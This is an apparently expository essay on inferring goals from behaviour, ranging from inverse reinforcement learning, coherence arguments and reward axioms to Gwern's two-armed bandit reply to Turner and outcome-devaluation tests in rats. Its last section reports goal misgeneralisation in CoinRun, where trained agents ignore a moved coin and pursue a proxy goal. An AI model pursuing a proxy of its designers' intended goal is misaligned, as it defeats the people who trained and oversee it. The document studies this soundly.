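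The method assumes that someone optimises the controller again for each environment. If the controller keeps its gain of 3 with the stronger cooler, the observer who fits a cost of error and effort infers 6*x*² + *u*², and the observer who fits error and rate of change infers 25*x*² + (*x*′)². No single combination of the three penalties fits both tanks, unless some weight is negative or all are zero. The cost (*u* + 3*x*)² still fits, because it penalises any action other than *u* = −3*x*. In the original tank, this cost equals (*x*′ + 2*x*)², which depends only on the path of the temperature, so it could have been mistaken for an objective about outcomes. The observers can tell that the controller follows a fixed rule only by seeing it in both tanks.

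Observing the agent in more environments does not remove every ambiguity. A cost of zero still fits any behaviour, and so does an objective that merely describes what the agent does, if the observer allows such objectives. The observer also cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from a different objective or from a failure to optimise without assuming something about how the agent makes mistakes.

### The dispute over coherence

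The same mathematical fact underlies a dispute about whether advanced AI will tend to pursue goals. According to coherence arguments, an agent does best, by its own lights, if it assigns consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximises their expected sum, called expected utility. Some people infer from this that capable AI systems will consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejects the inference. Grace (2021) reconstructs his argument and replies to it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

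Shah's argument starts with a creature that twitches on the ground. We can define a utility function that equals 1 if, after each possible history of the world, the creature does whatever it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The twitching then maximises expected utility. It is also hard to show that such a creature wastes its resources. Someone who buys a flight to Paris and another flight home has not been exploited for having inconsistent preferences if they wanted a trip to Paris. Since some utility function fits any behaviour, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility does not tell us how it will behave, and so cannot show that it is dangerous.

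Grace accepts that a coherent agent need not look goal-directed, but argues that coherence can still change how likely different behaviours are. She also thinks coherence concerns the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so an observer cannot establish it just by inventing ones that fit the agent's behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, but will probably settle the dispute and drive off.

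Her example is an AI assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evening. It ends up paying $6 for a membership whose morning classes it cannot use. Some utility function ranks that sequence highest. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Its makers may also correct it, or it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

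Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. She also expects the corrections to be small. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. She offers these as plausible hypotheses, without measurements, and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the arguments do not obviously apply to a creature without anything like preferences.

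Shah's construction therefore refutes the claim that coherence forces goal-directed behaviour, but Grace defends the weaker claim that coherence favours it. Her claim still needs a source of pressure towards such behaviour. The tank's controller doesn't provide one, because it contains a single number and has no conflicting preferences to repair. Any pressure to change it comes from its designer's preferences, which its behaviour does not reveal. Someone who cares about error and effort has a reason to raise the gain from 1.5 to 2, but the chemist who dislikes rapid changes does not.

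### What the reward axioms add

The twitching creature's utility function can depend on the entire past, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning usually depends only on the latest step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what this restriction rules out. They start from preferences over probability distributions of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions).

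If preferences satisfy four classical axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks options the same way the preferences do. Completeness requires that every pair of options be ranked, with ties allowed. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two be equally good. One can then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. This reward always exists, but computing it may require remembering the entire history.

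The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. It requires that placing a step *t* before two possible futures multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, whatever the futures are. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward *r* and a discount γ exist for which

*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*)

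where *t* · *h* is the history that begins with *t* and continues with *h*. A creature that strictly prefers to twitch left after one past and right after another violates this axiom, because no factor of zero or more can reverse a preference.

The axioms also exclude some sensible purposes. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest fares consistent with an average journey of at most 30 minutes. It prefers a plan that averages 25 minutes and earns £10 a trip to one that averages 35 minutes and earns £20. Now suppose each plan covers only half of the trips, and the other half follow a third plan with 10-minute journeys at £5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the company prefers the one that includes the £20 plan. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Abel and colleagues point out that independence also rules out risk-sensitive goals.

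Yet the axioms do not separate a lookup table from an agent with a goal. A reward of one point for each move that agrees with the grid table depends only on the current cell and the move, so it satisfies all five axioms. The theorem makes the reward unique up to a positive scale factor, but only given a ranking of all distributions of histories, including histories that the environment never produces. An observer of the agent's behaviour does not have this ranking and sees only what the agent chose from the options that one environment offered. The theorem therefore does not remove the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

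### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An observer can also measure how well assuming that a system has a goal predicts its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

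To compute it, one chooses a utility function and considers every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. For each level, one takes the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The MEG of a policy π is the accuracy of whichever of these models predicts it best, measured against a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max over models *m* of E_π [ Σ ( log *m*(*D* | what the agent observes) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

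The sum runs over the agent's decisions *D*, each with *n* options, and the average E_π is over the behaviour that π actually produces.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Under the models, the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β), where a larger β means a more competent mouse. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. For a uniform guess it is log ½, or −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always reaches the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

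Rescaling the utility does not change the score, and an agent always scores zero for outcomes it cannot influence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse reaches the cheese or avoids it.

When the goal is unknown, the observer computes MEG for each utility function in a class and takes the highest score. If the class contains every utility that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the observer needs to check only three cases: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and indifference. For larger classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility with a neural network and search for the best one by gradient ascent. This search may miss the maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

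They tested this in CliffWorld, a windy grid of four rows and ten columns in which an agent tries to reach a goal without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of optimisation. The score stayed high when the utility was treated as unknown. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward. The method correctly detected purposeful behaviour, but the goal that best fitted that behaviour was narrower than the one the designers set.

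The choice of variables matters for the same reason as the choice of costs in the tank. If the utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent is steering, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG also does not distinguish ends from means. If an agent's actions can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's.

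Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal. Their score for a policy is the ratio of two probabilities. The first is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and the second is the probability of drawing the policy itself at random. To estimate this ratio, they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, gave half of them optimal policies and half random ones, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent where it was, which random policies did more often. But the score depends on the distribution of rewards. A guard that stays at its post may be doing exactly what someone wants and still get a low score,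 because standing still is near-optimal for few randomly drawn reward functions.

MEG measures behaviour only in the conditions in which the agent acts. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that has learned to turn left scores 0.69 for cheese, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. If the cheese is on each side equally often, the left-turning mouse's score for cheese drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but their measure does not include them.

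## A two-armed bandit whose better arm changes

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained policy does not necessarily aim at reward just because designers selected it for the reward it collects. One reply to Turner uses a game with two levers to show that whether a policy aims at reward depends a lot on what it can remember and how its environment changes.

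### What reward does during training

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters so that actions followed by reward become more likely. If a designer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever leads the robot to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A robot may know that a button delivers its reward, but if training has only strengthened rubbish collection, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button.

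Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Some convergence theorems guarantee a policy that maximises reward, as in the grid world, but they assume that the learner takes every state and action into account, and real agents never explore that thoroughly.

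Turner has since narrowed the claim. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, which he said was not true in general. The essay now says that reward gives more weight to certain kinds of action in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without building a model of the environment. (He reconsidered part of it for language models in 2025.)

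### A swap after training

The writer Gwern Branwen answered Turner with the example of a two-armed bandit. Suppose that during training the left arm gives one point with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2. A network that takes no input can learn only the probability *p* of pulling left. It can store this as a number θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−θ).

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, adds α(1 − *p*) to θ after a rewarded pull of the left arm and subtracts α*p* after a rewarded pull of the right arm, where α sets the speed of learning. If the arms pay at rates *r*_L and *r*_R, the average change per pull is

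α *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*_L − *r*_R)

With α at 0.1, the network needs about 1,800 pulls to get from an even choice to *p* = 0.99. Training then stops and someone swaps the arms. The network keeps pulling left, and its average reward falls from 0.79 to 0.21. If training resumes, the average change has the same size as before but the opposite sign, so the network needs another 1,800 pulls to get back to an even choice. If *p* had reached 0.999, it would need about 17,000 because it would rarely try the right arm.

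A recurrent network feeds part of its activity back into itself, so it can carry information from one pull to the next. Gwern's second agent is such a network, trained by the same algorithm but with its past rewards as an input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times and then abruptly switches, although its weights are frozen. Its training must have included swaps, since otherwise nothing would have rewarded it for using its memory. Gwern concludes that a model-free algorithm can train a network that runs a model-based algorithm, and that this inner algorithm optimises reward. If so, the argument fails even when restricted to model-free training.

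The bandit supports part of this reply. It shows that policy-gradient training can produce more than fixed habits, but it cannot show that the recurrent network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. That would require a test in which the network had to choose between getting reward and completing the task, and in the bandit the task is to get reward.

### Belief in the current arm

The best policy for a swapping bandit follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the arms swap with probability 0.05 after each pull, and let *b* be the agent's belief that its current arm is the better one. The better arm fails with probability 0.2 and the worse one with probability 0.8, so after a failure the belief becomes

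0.2*b* / (0.2*b* + 0.8(1 − *b*))

The agent must then allow for a swap before the next pull. If the updated belief is *c*, the belief for the next pull is 0.95*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*).

An agent that knew for certain which arm was better one pull ago starts with a belief of 0.95 that the same arm is still better. One failure lowers this to 0.83, and the chance of a swap lowers it further, to 0.79, so the agent stays. A second failure lowers it to 0.49, and the agent changes arms. Wins alone can raise the belief only to 0.93, but from there the agent also switches after two failures. If the new arm fails on its first pull, belief in the old arm rises to 0.76 and the agent goes straight back. The number of failures it tolerates therefore depends on what happened earlier.

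This policy averages about 0.70 points a pull. Any policy that ignores its history, such as one that never switches, averages 0.5 because it pulls the better arm half the time. An agent that always knew the better arm would average 0.8.

The Bayesian agent does not need to look ahead. Because one arm is good exactly when the other is bad, a failure on the left is the same evidence as a win on the right, and both arms are equally informative. The agent never has to give up reward to learn, so it can pull whichever arm is more likely to be good, given its observations so far.

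### Speed and predictability

The usefulness of memory depends on the swap probability *s*. The belief for the next pull is *s* + (1 − 2*s*)*c*, so the factor 1 − 2*s* measures how much of what the agent has just learned still applies. At *s* = 0.05 the factor is 0.9. At *s* = 0.5 it is zero, so the belief is always one half and no policy can average more than 0.5. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, so a win is evidence that the other arm will be better next. At *s* = 0.95 the better arm changes on almost every pull, but memory helps exactly as much as at 0.05 because the changes are just as predictable.

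For *s* between 0.16 and 0.5, the belief that the current arm is the better one never gets high enough to stay above one half after a failure. The Bayesian policy is then to stay after a win and change arms after a failure, which gives an average reward of 0.68 − 0.36*s*.

| Environment | What the policy needs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden swaps, probability 0.05 or 0.95 | A belief built up over many pulls | about 0.70 |
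| Hidden swaps, probability 0.2 | The last arm and its result | 0.61 |
| Hidden swaps, probability 0.5 | Nothing | 0.50 |
| A lamp shows the better arm | The lamp | 0.80 |
| A swap after every pull, with the same arm always first | A clock | 0.80 |
| One swap in a million pulls, on average | Continued training | about 0.79 |

As in the grid world, the lamp makes a reactive policy optimal, and here that policy has only two entries. In the last row, the network without memory adapts to the change because its training never stops. It must pull each arm at least 1 per cent of the time, or its probability of pulling one arm gets so close to 1 that it adapts too slowly after a swap. With this minimum and α at 0.1, it loses about 1,060 points per swap, which is negligible over a million pulls but far too much over twenty.

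Suppose an agent counts as competent if its average is within 0.03 points a pull of the best possible. With hidden, random swaps, continued training alone meets this standard if the arms swap less than about once in 45,000 pulls. A policy that never switches arms meets it if the swap probability is between about 0.42 and 0.58. At other swap rates, only a policy that uses its history meets it. The limit of one swap in 45,000 pulls depends on the speed of training, but the limits of 0.42 and 0.58 follow from the bandit.

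Memory is also useful only if the agent has enough time to benefit from it. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) combined mathematical analysis with trained networks and found that training produces a fixed behaviour when the relevant part of the environment never varies, or when adapting would help a great deal but the agent could not do it soon enough to benefit. Suppose one lever always gives 0.3 points, and one of a thousand others always gives a full point while the rest give nothing. An agent with 100,000 pulls should search for the good lever, but an agent with 20 should take the 0.3 every time.

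### Recurrent networks trained on bandits

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had already run an experiment very close to Gwern's example. They used a policy-gradient method to train a recurrent network with 48 memory units on two-armed bandits. The two payout probabilities always added to 1 and jumped during each episode of 100 pulls, often in some episodes and rarely in others. The network received its last action, the last reward and the pull number, but no label for the kind of episode.

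With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, and less than a learning rule from psychology that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. When Wang and colleagues fitted that rule to the network's choices, the fraction was higher in episodes with frequent jumps, so the network had learned to discount old evidence faster in those episodes. Networks without the reward input did no better than chance on bandits with fixed odds.

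Researchers call this meta-learning because slow training on many related tasks produces a network that learns quickly within each one. Wang and colleagues found that what the network learns is tailored to its training tasks. Networks trained on bandits with linked arms, where one arm's payout implies the other's, did worse on bandits with independent arms than networks trained on independent arms.

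An agent trained on the swapping bandit with a swap probability of 0.2 learns to stay after a win and change after a failure. If someone then stops its learning and raises the probability to 0.8, it averages 0.39, less than an agent that never switches, although the opposite rule would average 0.61. The trained agent can follow any number of swaps of the kind it was trained on, but it can't adapt to a change in how the arms swap.

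In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined how closely such networks resemble a Bayesian agent on the inside. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the optimal solution. The odds were fixed within each 20-step episode. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

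They also tried to translate each agent's memory states into the other's. They could recover the Bayesian agent's state and choices from the network's state, but the reverse translation was less accurate. A Bayesian agent that sees heads, tails, heads ends up in the same state as one that sees tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter. The networks may keep the two histories apart, because nothing in training rewards merging them.

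For the bandits, this evidence about internal structure is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. Even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history a different state, from which a translator can extract the necessary information. The experiments are good evidence that training favours Bayesian behaviour on small problems with known solutions, but Mikulik and colleagues caution that training may not find the optimal policy in more complex tasks.

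### Adapting in context

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can use their recent history without a recurrent state because they receive it again as input at every step. This input is called the context, and in-context reinforcement learning means using it to adapt while the weights stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this field and identifies stale evidence as the central difficulty. In a bandit with fixed odds, every past pull is useful. After the arms swap odds, earlier wins point to the wrong arm, but those wins become useful again if the arms swap back.

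Run and Ding also warn that an average score can hide a failure to adapt. If the better arm changes only once in a test of 1,000 pulls, after pull 950, an agent that never switches arms averages 0.77, while an agent that always knows the better arm averages at most 0.80. They recommend reporting how quickly an agent recovers after each change.

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can achieve the lowest possible growth rate of dynamic regret in a changing bandit. Dynamic regret is the shortfall against an agent that always pulls whichever arm is best at the time. If the total amount of change is bounded, regret over *T* pulls grows as *T*^(2/3), so eight times as many pulls bring four times the regret. In the swapping bandit, the total amount of change keeps growing, and even the Bayesian agent keeps falling short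 by about 0.10 points a pull. The transformer in the proof has an architecture designed for changing environments and learns by supervised training, so the proof does not show that training on reward would produce the same ability.

Training on reward may fail to find an adaptive policy even when that policy is the best one available. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares several ways of training language models to play bandits. One uses a training signal from UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has tried less often. Models trained this way consistently beat models trained only on the bandit's reward, because it is hard to tell which early choices deserve credit for rewards that come much later.

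Language models without such training have a mixed record. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. One arm paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped once, after 50 pulls. Centaur responded only weakly to the swap on average, and in some runs it kept pulling the first arm to the end. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals, but that exposure was not enough to make it adapt reliably.

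*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model playing bandits with fixed odds. When both arms gave rewards equally often, DeepSeek at one setting chose each about half the time on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.45, compared with 0.18 for people, so many runs must have stayed almost entirely with one arm. Sticking to one arm loses no reward when the arms are equal, and the models got about as much reward as chance would give. The same habit would lose a lot of reward if the better arm changed. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

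### Learning that continues after the change

An agent can also keep training after a change, but its old experience can then interfere. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests this with Catch, a simple game in which the controls reverse partway through. It compares DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, with Disco, a learning rule that has its own memory. Disco did much better after the reversal. But when the experimenters emptied DQN's store at the moment of the reversal, DQN did better than Disco, so its original deficit came largely from the data it had kept.

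Recovery depends on the kind of change as well as the method. In the same work, the algorithm A2C recovered almost completely when the sign of the reward flipped, but scored 0.33 out of 1 when the observations were reversed, while Disco scored 0.99.

An agent can detect some changes only by exploring. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, changed the rules of small grid worlds while agents continued learning. When a door that had opened with a yellow key began to require a blue one, two agents that learned models of their environment recovered sooner than PPO, a model-free policy-gradient method. In another world, deadly lava became safe and opened up a shortcut, but Dreamer, one of the two model-learning agents, never found it. The old route still worked, so Dreamer could not detect the change from its score.

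If the policy is a large network, continued training can also make it worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, describe two traps that can cause this. In the first, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs freezes because its input has become negative in every situation. Small changes to its weights then no longer affect its output, so training leaves them as they are. In the second, two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive identical corrections and stay identical, so the network has one fewer useful unit than it seems to have.

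Researchers do not agree on what causes the loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes the cause as unknown and measures plasticity only indirectly, through performance. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that attributes the loss to two features of reinforcement learning. The agent's data change as its policy changes, and its targets also change because they are based partly on its own earlier value estimates. According to this analysis, the corrections to the network then become smaller and less varied.

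Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions of agents learning three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but help preserve it in easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity, such as resetting parts of the network, made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than plasticity loss.

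All this weakens the assumption that retraining can handle slow change. The one-number network relearns at the same speed after every swap, but a large network may take longer with each one. Designers therefore have a practical reason to prefer a policy that adapts with its weights frozen, even where the bandit alone does not require one.

### When planning pays

Planning has no advantage in the two-armed bandit, where each choice leads directly to its payout. It can help when a reward is several steps away. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a model-free method, updates the value of each state from the value of the next one. In the simplest form of TD learning, the effect of moving a reward spreads back one step per trip, so a change at the end of a ten-step path takes about ten trips to affect the first choice. A planner that learns the reward's new location can change its first step immediately.

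In *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, Simon and Daw (2011) found in theory and simulations that this advantage over TD learning is greatest when rewards change quickly and contain little noise. If rewards change slowly, TD learning has time to catch up, and if they are noisy, a planner cannot rely on a single surprising result either. They then varied the speed of change and the noise in a decision-making experiment, and people shifted between the two strategies as predicted.

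Something other than planning can produce behaviour that looks like planning. Wang and colleagues tested a recurrent network on a task in which each first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and one place gives rewards much more often. If a choice leads to the less likely place and a reward follows, a planner switches to the other choice, because it leads to that place more reliably. An agent acting on simple habit repeats the choice that came before the reward. The network behaved like the planner, although it was trained with a model-free method.

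Wang and colleagues suspect that it was not planning. The odds of reaching each place never changed, so the network only needed to remember which place was giving reward and have a fixed first choice for each of the two possibilities. That is the same kind of memory as the belief in the bandit. They ran another experiment with eleven levers, in which one lever gave little reward but revealed which of the others gave five points. The trained network pulled the informative lever first and then stayed with the one it indicated. "Pull the informative lever, then the one it indicates" is also a fixed rule, although giving up reward for information looks like foresight.

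### A rule that replaces the network

Gwern makes the same concession about the swapping bandit. Once a recurrent network has solved it, a programmer can replace the network with a single if-then rule that keeps the last arm if recent rewards exceed a threshold and otherwise switches. An even simpler rule is to switch arms after two failures in a row. With a swap probability of 0.05, its average reward is 0.696, almost exactly the same as the full Bayesian calculation's, and it stores only the current arm and whether the last pull on it failed.

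This rule adapts without retraining and meets a strict standard of competence. It steers towards the better arm after every swap, but it makes no predictions, compares no consequences and does not represent the outcome it brings about. It favours reward because the programmer made failures, not wins, trigger a change.

A recurrent network may contain much more than this rule, including estimates of reward that guide its choices, but its success on the bandit is not evidence that it does. Theorems about agents that must reach many different goals can show that such an agent needs a memory that tracks the hidden regime, but a fixed rule could still choose actions using that memory. To find out whether a particular network plans or has an internal objective, researchers would have to examine its workings or test it on changes the short rule cannot handle.

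## Trained agents tested after the goal is moved

Researchers can test whether an agent is pursuing an outcome by moving the outcome or changing its value, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Psychologists devised this test for rats, and computer scientists later adapted it for neural networks.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, experimenters then give it pellets and an injection that makes it ill, until it rejects the pellets. Finally, they let it press the lever again but deliver no pellets, and compare its pressing with that of rats that received the same pellets and injections on separate days. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains how psychologists interpret the result. If the rat presses less than the comparison rats,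 it has learned that the lever produces pellets, and it presses only while it values them. If it presses as much as they do, even though it would refuse a pellet, it is acting out of habit.

Experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because a rat that received them could learn that pressing now has an unpleasant result. Without them, the rat must combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now repellent. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, state the same requirement more generally: the agent must know what the action leads to and evaluate that outcome by its current needs. The optimal table for the grid world would fail because it lists moves but not their outcomes. However, an agent could pass with little foresight, using only a stored link from lever to pellet and a rule against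 actions that lead to something repellent.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning than after filling up on another flavour. Fullness alone cannot explain the difference, because the mice had filled up in both cases.

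Habits tend to form sooner on an interval schedule, where food follows the first press after a certain time, than on a ratio schedule, where food follows a certain number of presses. One explanation is that on an interval schedule, a rat's rate of pressing has little effect on how much it eats. Suppose the interval averages 30 seconds and a rat presses at random moments, 30 times a minute. Once food becomes available, the rat takes another 2 seconds on average to press, so it gets a pellet every 32 seconds. If it presses twice as fast, it gets one every 31 seconds, or only 3 per cent more food. On a ratio schedule, pressing twice as fast would double the food. Bouton notes that few experiments have tested whether this difference explains the habits that come with long practice.

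Long practice does not always produce a habit. Rats with continuous access to a lever can form one after about 360 rewards, but rats in Bouton's laboratory that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. About half of those tones ended without a pellet. When every tone brought at least one, rats formed a habit, even though they received the same total number of pellets as rats rewarded in only half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. Predictability cannot be the whole explanation, because when the signal was the insertion of the lever, rats formed habits whether pellets came with every insertion or only half of them.

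Other experiments count against a simple progression from goal to habit. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that earned sugar water with every fifth press still responded to devaluation after 43 sessions. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, used an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds and found sensitivity to devaluation midway through training but not early or late. Having a choice of rewards may also help keep behaviour goal-directed. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats that worked under several schedules for different outcomes stayed goal-directed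 even after extensive training.

One animal can also show habitual and goal-directed control at the same time. According to *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with extended training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but licked less and checked for the reward less often. A single test result can therefore establish only whether a particular behaviour is goal-directed, not whether the whole animal is.

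### When the outcome has not lost its value

Experimenters have had much less success producing habits in people. In one early study, participants who had pressed keys for snacks for three days kept pressing after eating their fill, but those who had pressed for only one day did not. De Wit and colleagues then ran five experiments, two of them with the same task, and none showed that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation.

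Later attempts to replicate the original study also found no effect of training, but most participants in both groups kept responding for the devalued snack. Some researchers concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the snack had not lost its value. A person who is full may still want to collect food for later, or may think that a high total is the point of the experiment. They used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by changing it so that participants lost money. Among 107 participants, the amount of training again made no difference, but most now adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

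Persistence is therefore evidence of habit only if the outcome has lost its value for the agent, not just for the experimenter. This is a serious difficulty with trained networks, because if designers decide that a coin is worth nothing after a network has stopped learning, the network receives no information about the decision. They can, however, move the coin to another place where the network can see it.

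### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives 10 points, the only points in the game. They trained a network without memory on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, using the policy-gradient method PPO. The layout changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reliably reached the coin.

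Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles, whereas an agent whose capabilities had failed would have died or got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the training reward.

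An agent that is running to the right will collect many coins because they lie in its path, so counting them can hide the failure. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The paper promotes a rival training method, but its figures fit those of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent missed the coin only slightly less often than an agent that could not see it.

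When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and larger shares increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The agent could then reach coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

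Going for the coin added very little to average reward in training, because the coin was randomly placed in only 2 per cent of levels. Suppose an agent ignores the coin but otherwise plays perfectly, and collects 55.5 per cent of the randomly placed coins in passing. Averaged over all training levels, it loses 0.02 × 0.445 × 10, or about 0.09 points a level, which is less than 1 per cent of the maximum. This agent would still count as competent by a standard that tolerates 1 per cent regret. An agent could therefore meet that standard without going for the coin, but training still favoured agents that went for it.

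Varying the goal's position a little during training is not always enough to stop agents from relying on its location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with randomly placed cheese, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

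### Rival goals in the same training data

In the original training levels, an agent earns the same 10 points whether it heads for the coin, the end of the level or the wall, or just keeps moving right, so no amount of training on those levels can distinguish between these goals by reward. Reward does favour skilled play, because the layouts vary and an agent that had memorised one route would fail on the next level. The agent stayed competent in the test because training had varied the obstacles, but it no longer seemed to aim for the coin, because training had never varied the coin's position.

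Which of the rival goals an agent learns depends on the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that offer more frequent success. A second maze experiment rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a random place, so that position was no longer a clue. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.

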